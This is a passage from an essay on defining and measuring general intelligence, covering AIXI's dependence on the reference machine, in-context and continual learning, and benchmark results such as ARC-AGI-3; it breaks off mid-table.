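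Legg and Hutter (2007) knew that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine what happens without that restriction and describe their results as "entirely negative".

### An AIXI that never explores

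AIXI's initial beliefs about its environment also depend on the reference machine. Experience corrects poor initial beliefs in an agent that only makes predictions. It sees what comes next whether or not its guess was right, so a poor choice of reference machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its experience may not correct its beliefs.

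Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of initial beliefs that can make AIXI follow almost any rule. They start with an arbitrary computable policy, such as "always play the left-hand slot machine". They then add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it, and they give this environment a very large weight.

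Suppose rewards are scaled so that the most an agent can earn is 1, and AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in the punishing environment. If it tries the right-hand machine, it can expect at most about 0.01, because there is only a 1 per cent chance of getting anything. If the left-hand machine pays 10 per cent of the time, AIXI will keep playing it, even if the other pays 90 per cent of the time. It never finds out that it would not be punished for switching, because the punishing environment looks just like a normal one to an agent that always obeys.

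Leike and Hutter point out that under these conditions AIXI still learns to predict the rewards from its own policy accurately, so in this example it would learn how often the left-hand machine pays. But this knowledge doesn't improve its choices. When it has to predict a series of binary digits, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

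AIXI disobeys only if it expects almost no reward from obeying, since it then has little to lose. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that does this. Averaged over time, it eventually performs as well as possible whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

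### How far the scores can move

The same construction makes scores on Legg and Hutter's measure depend heavily on the reference machine. AIXI's beliefs and the measure each require a choice of reference machine, and AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the two choices match.

| Fixed | Free to choose | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | AIXI's reference machine | AIXI scores close to the minimum |
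| AIXI | The measure's reference machine | AIXI scores close to 0, and the best agent close to 1 |
| Any computable policy | The measure's reference machine | That policy scores close to the maximum |

The last row includes the policy of doing nothing. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, a single environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight. In that environment, one first action leads to full reward for ever and the other leads to none. Every agent therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Learning can't help with that choice, because the agent makes it before it has any experience.

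Leike and Hutter also construct a reference machine on which all agents get the same score if only a fixed number of rounds count. For each environment, the machine gives equal weight to every version that swaps the actions in some of the rounds. The 1,024 orders in the two-button game are related in this way, since each is AAAAAAAAAA with the buttons swapped in certain rounds. So a no-free-lunch result can hold even with weights based on program length.

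These results refute the claim that a high $\Upsilon$ requires learning on every reference machine. They weaken the claim less for ordinary programming languages. In such a language, a program for "A always pays" is about as long as one for "B always pays", so the two environments have similar weights and an agent that can't tell them apart beforehand needs to adapt. The symmetrical weights that Alexander and Hutter proposed guarantee a similar balance. They would rule out the example with 99.9 per cent of the weight on one environment, because its mirror image would need the same weight.

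There is no agreed account of which reference machines are natural. Leike and Hutter regard the ones in their proofs as unnatural, but the obvious test doesn't reliably exclude them. That test requires the translators between a natural machine and a standard one to be short. For the dogmatic prior in the slot-machine example, translating from the standard language takes about 7 bits, and the translator in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter add that such a test only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

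### Weights taken from the real world

Goertzel makes this relativity explicit by letting the evaluator choose the weights, with separate probabilities for goals and environments. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates his definition of "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's expected performance on goals and environments drawn from these distributions, over the time that suits each goal. In simplified form, it is

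$$\sum_{\mu}\sum_{g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g)\,V(\pi,\mu,g)$$

where $\nu(\mu)$ is the probability of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $V$ is the agent's expected performance on that goal in that environment. With probabilities based on what people or practical AI systems actually encounter, making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen can count for more than finding a pattern in a very simple string of digits. Goertzel also proposes a measure of how general an agent is, to distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

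Whether Goertzel's definition requires learning, and how much, depends on the probabilities of the environments, which the definition doesn't specify. Suppose a company makes cleaning robots for a housing estate where 99 per cent of the flats have the same floor plan. A robot with that plan built in will do well without learning anything about the flats. If the company sells the robots across the country, no single plan is likely enough to rely on, and a robot has to learn the layout of each new home.

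In a second version, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", Goertzel divides performance on each goal by the computing effort the agent spent on it. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) consider this kind of weighting "seriously flawed", because an agent that acts randomly but extremely fast can score very highly. Like Yudkowsky's ratio, this version can penalise an agent for the computation that learning takes.

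Schaul and colleagues would instead give every agent the same amount of time and let it decide how much to spend on learning. Rewards in the learning phase don't count, so an agent isn't marked down for its early mistakes. When the agent is ready, it switches irreversibly to an evaluation phase, and its score is its average reward from then on. An agent that solves problems by reasoning, without learning, can skip the learning phase, so learners and non-learners are scored on the same scale.

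### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025, a public argument about whether human intelligence is general raised the question of which environments count. LeCun said it is not general, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disagreed. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, set out his side and report the replies. The argument involves both what people can do now and what they could learn to do.

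There is little disagreement about what people can do. An educated adult can plan a journey, recognise a face, follow an argument and walk over rough ground, but usually can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that evolution equipped people for tasks that mattered to survival. This is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. A person's abilities therefore look broad if everyday human tasks get most of the weight, and narrow if all computable tasks count.

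The disagreement is about what people could learn. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They held that the human brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and is therefore "extremely general".

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can't adapt to every task at a high level. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He has gone about as far as human learning can go in chess, yet an ordinary computer program easily beats him. They doubt that the brain can compute everything a computer can, even approximately, and say it wouldn't matter much if it could, because people have limited time, memory and attention.

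The two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of time. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out a chess program's calculations by hand. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position every second would need more than six years to check as many as it did in one second. Hassabis and Musk can accept this and still call the brain general in principle, while LeCun can reply that nobody will ever play a game of chess that way.

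Being able to carry out any calculation is also different from being able to learn anything. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it doesn't learn new skills unless somebody installs a program that learns. To show that people could learn any computable task, Hassabis and Musk would also need to show that people could discover the right method from experience, or that somebody could always teach it to them.

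Goldfeder and colleagues also make a weaker argument, that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions, where a function is a rule that gives an output for every input. The claim is true, but the argument counts every function equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. The number of ways to answer yes or no to every string of 20 binary digits is itself more than 300,000 digits long. Almost all of these sets of answers follow no pattern, so no learner could predict the answers it hadn't seen. Failing at such tasks doesn't make people less general than any other learner.

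The Carlsen example is more convincing, because chess has simple rules and computers play it much better than he does. It shows that human learning has limits even on orderly tasks, but not how broad that learning is overall. Both sides attribute people's breadth mainly to learning. Hassabis and Musk consider the brain general because of what it could learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues credit people with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range of tasks they evolved for.

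## Whether learning must continue after training

People keep learning throughout their lives, while most AI models do nearly all of their learning before anyone uses them. Some researchers think a system that learns enough skills in training may not need to learn any more. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on the tasks involved is easy to collect.

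Others think a general intelligence has to be able to learn new tasks after training. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team argues in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) that any agent with limited resources will face some tasks that it can't do at the first attempt but could do after a little feedback. If it can't use the feedback, it will keep failing at them.

An agent can use feedback without changing its parameters, though, because a network with fixed parameters can still learn through its memory.

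### How a fixed network learns

Meta-learning means training a system on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, gives the example of mazes. An agent that trains in only one maze learns the way through it, but if it trains in many, it learns how to explore a maze it has never seen.

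They work through a simpler case in which a network predicts coin tosses. The trainer picks a coin with a random bias and tosses it ten times, without revealing the bias. Before each toss, the network gives a probability of heads. The trainer then wipes the network's memory and picks another coin. After every batch of coins, the training method adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the network works like this:

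$$(\text{prediction}_t,\; m_t) = f(x_{t-1},\; m_{t-1})$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x_{t-1}$ is the latest toss and $m$ is the memory. Each toss changes the memory, which in turn changes the next prediction. If every bias was equally likely in training, the best prediction after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 50 per cent before the first toss, 60 per cent after two heads and a tail, and 83 per cent after nine heads in ten tosses. Bayes' rule gives the same answers, but nobody has to program the rule into the network. Among training sequences that start with two heads and a tail, the next toss is heads about 60 per cent of the time, so the network does best by predicting 60 per cent.

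Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences. Its memory states formed almost the same pattern as a grid of counts of heads and tails, in which "heads, tails" leads to the same place as "tails, heads". In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to choosing between slot machines, and found that the trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesian ones and did similar calculations internally.

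AIXI, the top-scoring agent on Legg and Hutter's measure, does this kind of updating over all computable environments. A meta-trained network approximates this updating for the kinds of task it trained on. The network adapts its behaviour to each new coin, but wiping its memory removes everything it learned about the last one. It is therefore much like the coin player with a fixed rule, except that training found the rule.

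### The Adaptive Agent

The DeepMind team used the same method in a much richer setting. They built a generator of simulated 3D worlds with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. In one world, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, and other objects appear in their place. The agent has a first-person view and gets a reward while a stated goal is met. Some of the rules may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination can make the goal unreachable.

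Each attempt at a task lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory until the task changes. The agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and an automatic method chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

The team then fixed the agent's parameters and gave it 1,000 new tasks. On more than 80 per cent of them, it scored higher when it had more attempts. It kept improving with up to 13 attempts, although it had never had more than six in training. On 30 hand-designed tasks, the agent improved about as quickly as human players did. The comparison of their scores is less reliable, because the players complained of lag.

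People could solve a few tasks that the agent couldn't. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in the training worlds. Training had taught the agent how to learn new tasks, but mainly in the ways that training had rewarded.

### How far in-context learning reaches

Language models can also learn from their input while their parameters stay fixed. If someone gives a model a few examples of an unusual way to label customer complaints, it can often label the next complaint correctly. A prominent explanation of this in-context learning is that, as in the coin case, the examples are evidence about which task from the training text the user has in mind.

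*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that this explanation assumes the training text contained the task, which is often untrue. Suppose an ideal Bayesian predictor is trained only on fair coins and coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time, and is then given a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. It will become almost certain that the coin is fair and keep predicting a 50 per cent chance of heads, however many tails come up. It initially gave the true bias a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

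A real network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so it might do better or worse on an unfamiliar coin than exact Bayesian updating would. It may also manage a new task by combining familiar ones, and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* analyses long tasks this way. For example, a model that has never planned a village fête may have seen plenty of budgets, rotas and letters to the council, and might combine what it learned from them to plan one.

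The variety of training tasks affects which learning method a network acquires. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) warns that training on many similar tasks can produce a method that works on new tasks only if they are of the same kind. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such differences by treating a model's method as the best adaptation to its training data that its limited computing power allows. More variety isn't always better, though. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that giving more weight to unusual tasks helps a model identify the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise less well, especially from little data.

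*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models learn from material they can't have seen. Its 500 documents, written by experts, contain new or obscure knowledge. One describes the legal system of a fictional country, whose laws the model has to apply to new cases. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so success depends almost entirely on learning from them. With the documents, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. The models did worst, at 11.8 per cent, when they had to discover patterns in data or work within a simulated environment.

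Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but the scores show that a model can have information without learning from it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to the task or the document. It also tested twelve methods of helping models use the documents, which did little better than putting the whole document in the input.

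### The saxophone lesson

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent can base each action on its complete history, so it never has to store what it learns in its parameters. A real model can process only a limited amount of input, and by default it starts each conversation with no record of the previous one. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, which reflects this problem.

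Dwarkesh Patel, on whose podcast Bricken spoke, disagrees with him because of it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. He thinks users have to teach language models in much the same way. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions get better after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but the model loses the improvement when the session ends.

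Keeping a summary of the session helps only partly. Patel found that the coding tool Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary omitted the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

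Some replies attribute the problem to how people use the models. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, says the limitations exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, writes that once he works out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. This is a good point about usefulness, since working instructions can be reused, but in these cases the user rather than the model has learned how to get the result.

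Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger objection in a comment below Patel's essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that developers could train a model on its own work in a similar way. Models are worse than people at judging their own results and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree. He thinks better continual learning may well come from building on in-context learning. In 2025, he believed that something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks.

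In 2025 developers were paying for special training in skills such as browsing the web and using Excel. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. Neither claim is convincing. A person who learns Excel can do only one person's work with it, but developers can train a model once and run millions of copies, so training in advance may be worth paying for even if the model could learn Excel on the job. The second claim assumes that AGI has to learn on the job, which Bricken's side disputes. Patel expects gradual progress. He predicted that companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

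Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give an even larger role to learning during use. They accept that training on human data has made language models very general, but they expect future agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience.

### Notes or new parameters

Researchers published several tests of continual learning in 2026. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate learning from existing ability by running each system twice, with and without its memory of earlier problems. They calculate

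$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{no memory}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{no memory}}}$$

where $r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A system that scores 0.4 without its memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25 per cent.

In one of the six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. It can look things up 15 times per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer look-ups. A system that remembers what the labels mean should need fewer look-ups over time. Halfway through, the database changes and some of this knowledge becomes wrong.

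The best system, which kept the whole record of earlier problems in its input, had a gain of 25.4 per cent across the six tasks. With GPT-5.4, keeping the record gave a gain of 20.1 per cent, while letting the model write its own notes gave 7.8 per cent. Systems often repeated early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong. These results support the view that long inputs can produce real learning, but even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

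*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests longer pieces of professional work. It has 120 tasks with five levels each, and a system must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a computer chip's design, then uses the findings to diagnose a fault, repair it, check its security and write a notice for customers. The models' parameters stay fixed, but the systems can keep notes and skills from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Unlike Asawa and colleagues' gain, this score doesn't separate learning from what the model could already do, so a system might fail only because the work was too hard.

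Neither study tested systems that change their parameters in use. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared such systems with ones that keep notes, using puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. Each system worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, with each rule returning several times after a gap. Every wrong answer and every example it asked for counted against it. The researchers then stopped it from learning and tested it on new puzzles, some with the same 25 rules and some with 100 new ones.

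The table shows how much a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, saved compared with the same system when it kept nothing.

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | None measurable | None measurable |
| A stronger model's notes, with expert advice for both models | 34% | None measurable |
| The examples it had paid for | 37% | None measurable |
| A program for each rule | 65% | None measurable |
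| Changes to its parameters | 57% | 29% |

The model whose parameters changed solved about half of the 100 puzzles with new rules, up from 18. Part of this gain came from learning to use the software that ran the test, since before this training the model solved 31 without that software. The model also had a lot of help, because it learned by imitating a stronger model that had read expert advice.

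Notes failed partly because the software often didn't show the model the right one. When the stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, played for itself, it wrote down a rule for every type of puzzle. But the software showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known, so the right note appeared on only 40 of 154 occasions. Better software could fix this. The result for new rules would be harder to explain away, because even good notes didn't help. With expert advice, the larger model GPT-6 Luna saved 62 to 72 per cent on familiar rules but nothing measurable on new ones.

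This lends some support to Patel's saxophone analogy. A note can record the answer to a recurring problem, but practice can also improve performance on similar problems. However, Lenton and colleagues mostly tested small models on the easiest version of the puzzles, and stronger models may write more widely useful notes.

No finite system can remember an unlimited number of skills, so Ortega and colleagues proposed instead to judge continual learning by how quickly an agent regains a skill it has lost. A pianist who returns to a piece after ten years may play it badly at first but relearn it in an afternoon. By this standard, a system can learn continually without keeping every skill ready for use.

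### A general method or general data?

Whether training can supply enough skills in advance depends partly on where generality comes from. It could come from a learning method general enough to master almost any subject given data about it, or from data general enough that even an ordinary learning method can produce broad abilities from it.

People's achievements seem to support both explanations, a general method and very good data. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people had to learn skills evolution never gave them, which suggests a general method. But *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 blog post, answers a similar argument by noting that human society took a long time to get this far, with people building on the work of earlier generations. A chemical engineer today starts with centuries of other people's discoveries, so her success also depends on very good data.

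The two accounts imply different results on tasks far from the training data. A system with a general learning method may start badly at such a task but should improve with practice. If a system's breadth comes from its training data, practice should help much less there, and the best remedy would be more varied training.

The Adaptive Agent gives evidence for both. When the DeepMind team enlarged the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion, the agent adapted better to new ones, and its failure with the tool also fits the data account. But the learning system mattered too, because an equally large plain recurrent network, an older design, failed to adapt. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Since language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, this suggests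 that people have a better learning method, or at least a better starting point.

Meta-learning brings the accounts closer together, because ordinary training on sufficiently varied tasks can produce a general learning method. Ortega and colleagues write that a slow learning system with enough data and computation can learn "an entire reasoning procedure". Bricken's side could therefore accept that a general intelligence must learn new tasks after training, and still hold that training can give it everything it needs to learn them. It is still unclear how well such a method works beyond the tasks that produced it. Ortega and colleagues knew of no adequate way to describe what the training tasks must have in common with the new ones.

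## What tests of machines and people show about performance and learning

Researchers have compared performance and learning in simple programs, language models and people, and found that the best performers are not always the best learners. It therefore matters whether a definition of intelligence mentions performance or learning.

### Random programs as a test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found a way to estimate it. They generate environments by choosing the bits of a program at random. Each extra bit makes a particular program half as likely to come up, so short programs appear more often, much as the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula require. The estimate is then a simple average:

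$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V(\pi, p_i)$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the random programs, and $\hat V(\pi, p_i)$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ earns in one trial with program $p_i$.

The programs are written in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random values. In each round, the program reads the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness threw out programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round, since some of them would never finish. They ran each remaining program twice, reversing the sign of every reward the second time.

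In trials of 100,000 rounds, an agent that acted at random scored zero. An agent that tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations scored higher, and three versions of Q-learning did better still. Q-learning estimates how much future reward follows each action in each situation. It is similar to the agent in Legg and Hutter's series that keeps a table, but more capable. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that learns to predict its environment and plans by simulating possible futures, scored highest.

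All the learners scored lower in shorter trials. Their ranking stayed the same except that MC-AIXI lost its advantage, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. More planning also raised MC-AIXI's score, so scores on the test depend on more than learning.

The ranking is what Legg and Hutter would expect, but it doesn't show that success requires learning. Reversing the rewards, as in Alexander and Hutter's symmetrical version of the measure, gives any agent that ignores rewards a score of about zero. Legg and Veness also didn't test an agent that came with prepared strategies for many kinds of environment. Their agents differed in how they learned, so the test could only show which learning method did best.

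The study used a single reference machine. Small changes to it, such as giving the programs more symbols, didn't change the ranking, but a very different language might. The study describes its result as one data point supporting the view that simple, natural reference machines give sensible scores.

### People against Q-learning

In the same year, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues reported in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* that they had given a related test to people and to a Q-learning program. According to Legg and Veness, each environment had three, six or nine places with random connections between them. Rewards and punishments moved among them along a randomly chosen but fixed path. To do well, a player had to work out where each move led and how the rewards moved.

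The people did no better than the program, a short one that fills in a table. If the scores measured intelligence accurately, the program would be as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments were the problem, because the simple random patterns in them suit algorithms better than people.

This explanation is convincing. A person in an unfamiliar building can use what they know about doors, corridors and signs, but that knowledge is useless when places are connected at random. A computer can also easily store a table of nine places, which a person would find awkward to remember. Equal scores on such a narrow test are weak evidence of how well each learns elsewhere, since a person can learn a language or a trade and a table-keeping program can't.

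Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Later tests have used richer environments, in which human knowledge of objects and space is useful.

### Games without instructions

In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the player sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games instead. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

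The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven controls. The player might press a key and see a block move, push the block against a wall and see the wall vanish, and later discover that putting the block in a corner ends the level. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit its actions. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player discovered earlier.

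The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. To check that two games differed enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

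The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each one. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed it on their first encounter. The often-repeated claim that humans can solve all the games is true in this sense, but it doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all.

A player's score for a completed level is roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

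where $a$ is the number of actions the player took and $h$ is the median number among people who completed the level. Someone who takes 20 actions where people took 10 scores 25 per cent, and someone who takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A player can earn slightly more than 100 per cent on a level by beating the human figure, but this can't push the total for a game above 100. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels have more weight.

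Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5. A player who finishes all of them but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25 per cent. A player who matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent. The measure can therefore rank a quick learner who gets stuck above a slower one who finishes the game.

Only actions in the game count towards the score. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the score therefore penalises exploration heavily but ignores internal computation. It measures how efficiently a system uses data, as Chollet intended, but not how efficiently it uses computation, which Yudkowsky also cared about.

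### From under 1 per cent to 100

When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. The table shows how quickly this changed. Most of the later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The two November scores on the standard setup come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
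|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also reached 99.1 per cent in November, and three companies now have models that score above 97.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

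OpenAI had looked into this difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to keep interpreting the game from scratch. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent, because many people don't finish every level.

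Memory made an even bigger difference to GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across six reasoning settings, the model scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. Its parameters were the same throughout, so most of the difference between the setups must come from how much the model could keep of what it had seen and worked out.

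This is good evidence that the model used information from the games, because a player with a ready-made solution would have little to remember. But it doesn't measure learning alone, because a model that loses its reasoning also loses its plans, and would play worse even if it had known the rules all along.

Which setup is fairer depends on the question being asked. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed on the standard setup, which also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models on equal terms. The adapted setup is closer to Legg and Hutter's framework, in which an agent can use its whole history. A person playing the games also remembers their earlier thoughts.

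At its highest reasoning setting on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. By the test's measure, it adapts to new games more efficiently than people do. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI models to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won. The model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation it invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

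ARC Prize does not call the model an AGI. Unlike many real tasks, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

### Learning a game or recognising it

A high score could also reflect preparation. Chollet's formula counts built-in knowledge against a learner, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions. A model trained on thousands of similar games may need few actions because it has already learned what such games tend to contain.

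In 2024, some of the best systems on the first version of the ARC test continued training on the examples in each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that such systems, which do all their task-specific learning during the test, can outperform pretrained ones. But companies can also generate huge numbers of practice puzzles in advance, check the solutions automatically and train models on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with the earlier ARC tests, deliberately or not, and that it reduced or removed the need to learn during the test.

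In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours. This strongly suggests that it had seen ARC puzzles in training, but doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

Results on the second and third versions also show that success at one test of adaptation can be a poor predictor of success at another. According to ARC Prize, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9 and 81.7 per cent, but on ARC-AGI-3 Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4 per cent and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6 per cent. Differences in what the models could remember may explain some of this gap.

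The foundation tries to limit preparation for ARC-AGI-3 by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately making them unlike the public ones. It also leaves specially designed systems off its official leaderboard. Its own experiment showed that preparation can raise scores on some games without helping on others. With software designed by researchers who had seen three of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

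Sources disagree about why Claude Opus 5 did well on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, and so could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize credited the model's success to better reasoning.

Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have discovered them by playing. On another game, which combined its rules in a more unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had beaten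 Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games too, despite doing far worse overall. Both accept that Opus 5 improved on Witness as a whole, so its progress wasn't confined to one test.

Comparing a player's first attempt at a game with the shortest possible solution would help separate learning from preparation. Suppose the shortest solution takes 30 actions and people take 60 the first time, because they spend about 30 finding out how the game works. A model that takes 50 has probably explored too, but more efficiently. One that takes 31 has hardly explored, so it must have guessed the rules from the opening picture or known similar games. GPT-6 Astra's advantage over the human median doesn't show whether it explored more efficiently or hardly explored.

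Testers could also compare a second attempt in which the model remembers the first with one in which its memory has been wiped. If remembering the first attempt saves many actions, the model learned something from it. If it saves none, the model either knew enough beforehand or failed to learn.

### Two networks with the same skill

Researchers who train a model themselves can control what it has seen. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained small networks on puzzles resembling Sudoku. Each puzzle is a 6 by 6 grid in which every row and column contains the numbers 1 to 6. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. For example, a rule might require each number in the bottom row to be three more than the number at the top of its column, starting again from 1 after 6.

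They trained three versions of the network on 500 worlds, with 2,000 puzzles from each. The first version got only the unfinished puzzle. The second also got a short symbolic description of the extra rules, and the third got two solved puzzles from the same world. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles that each version solved completely, averaged over four training runs.

| What was new | Puzzle only | Rules described | Solved examples |
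|---|---|---|---|
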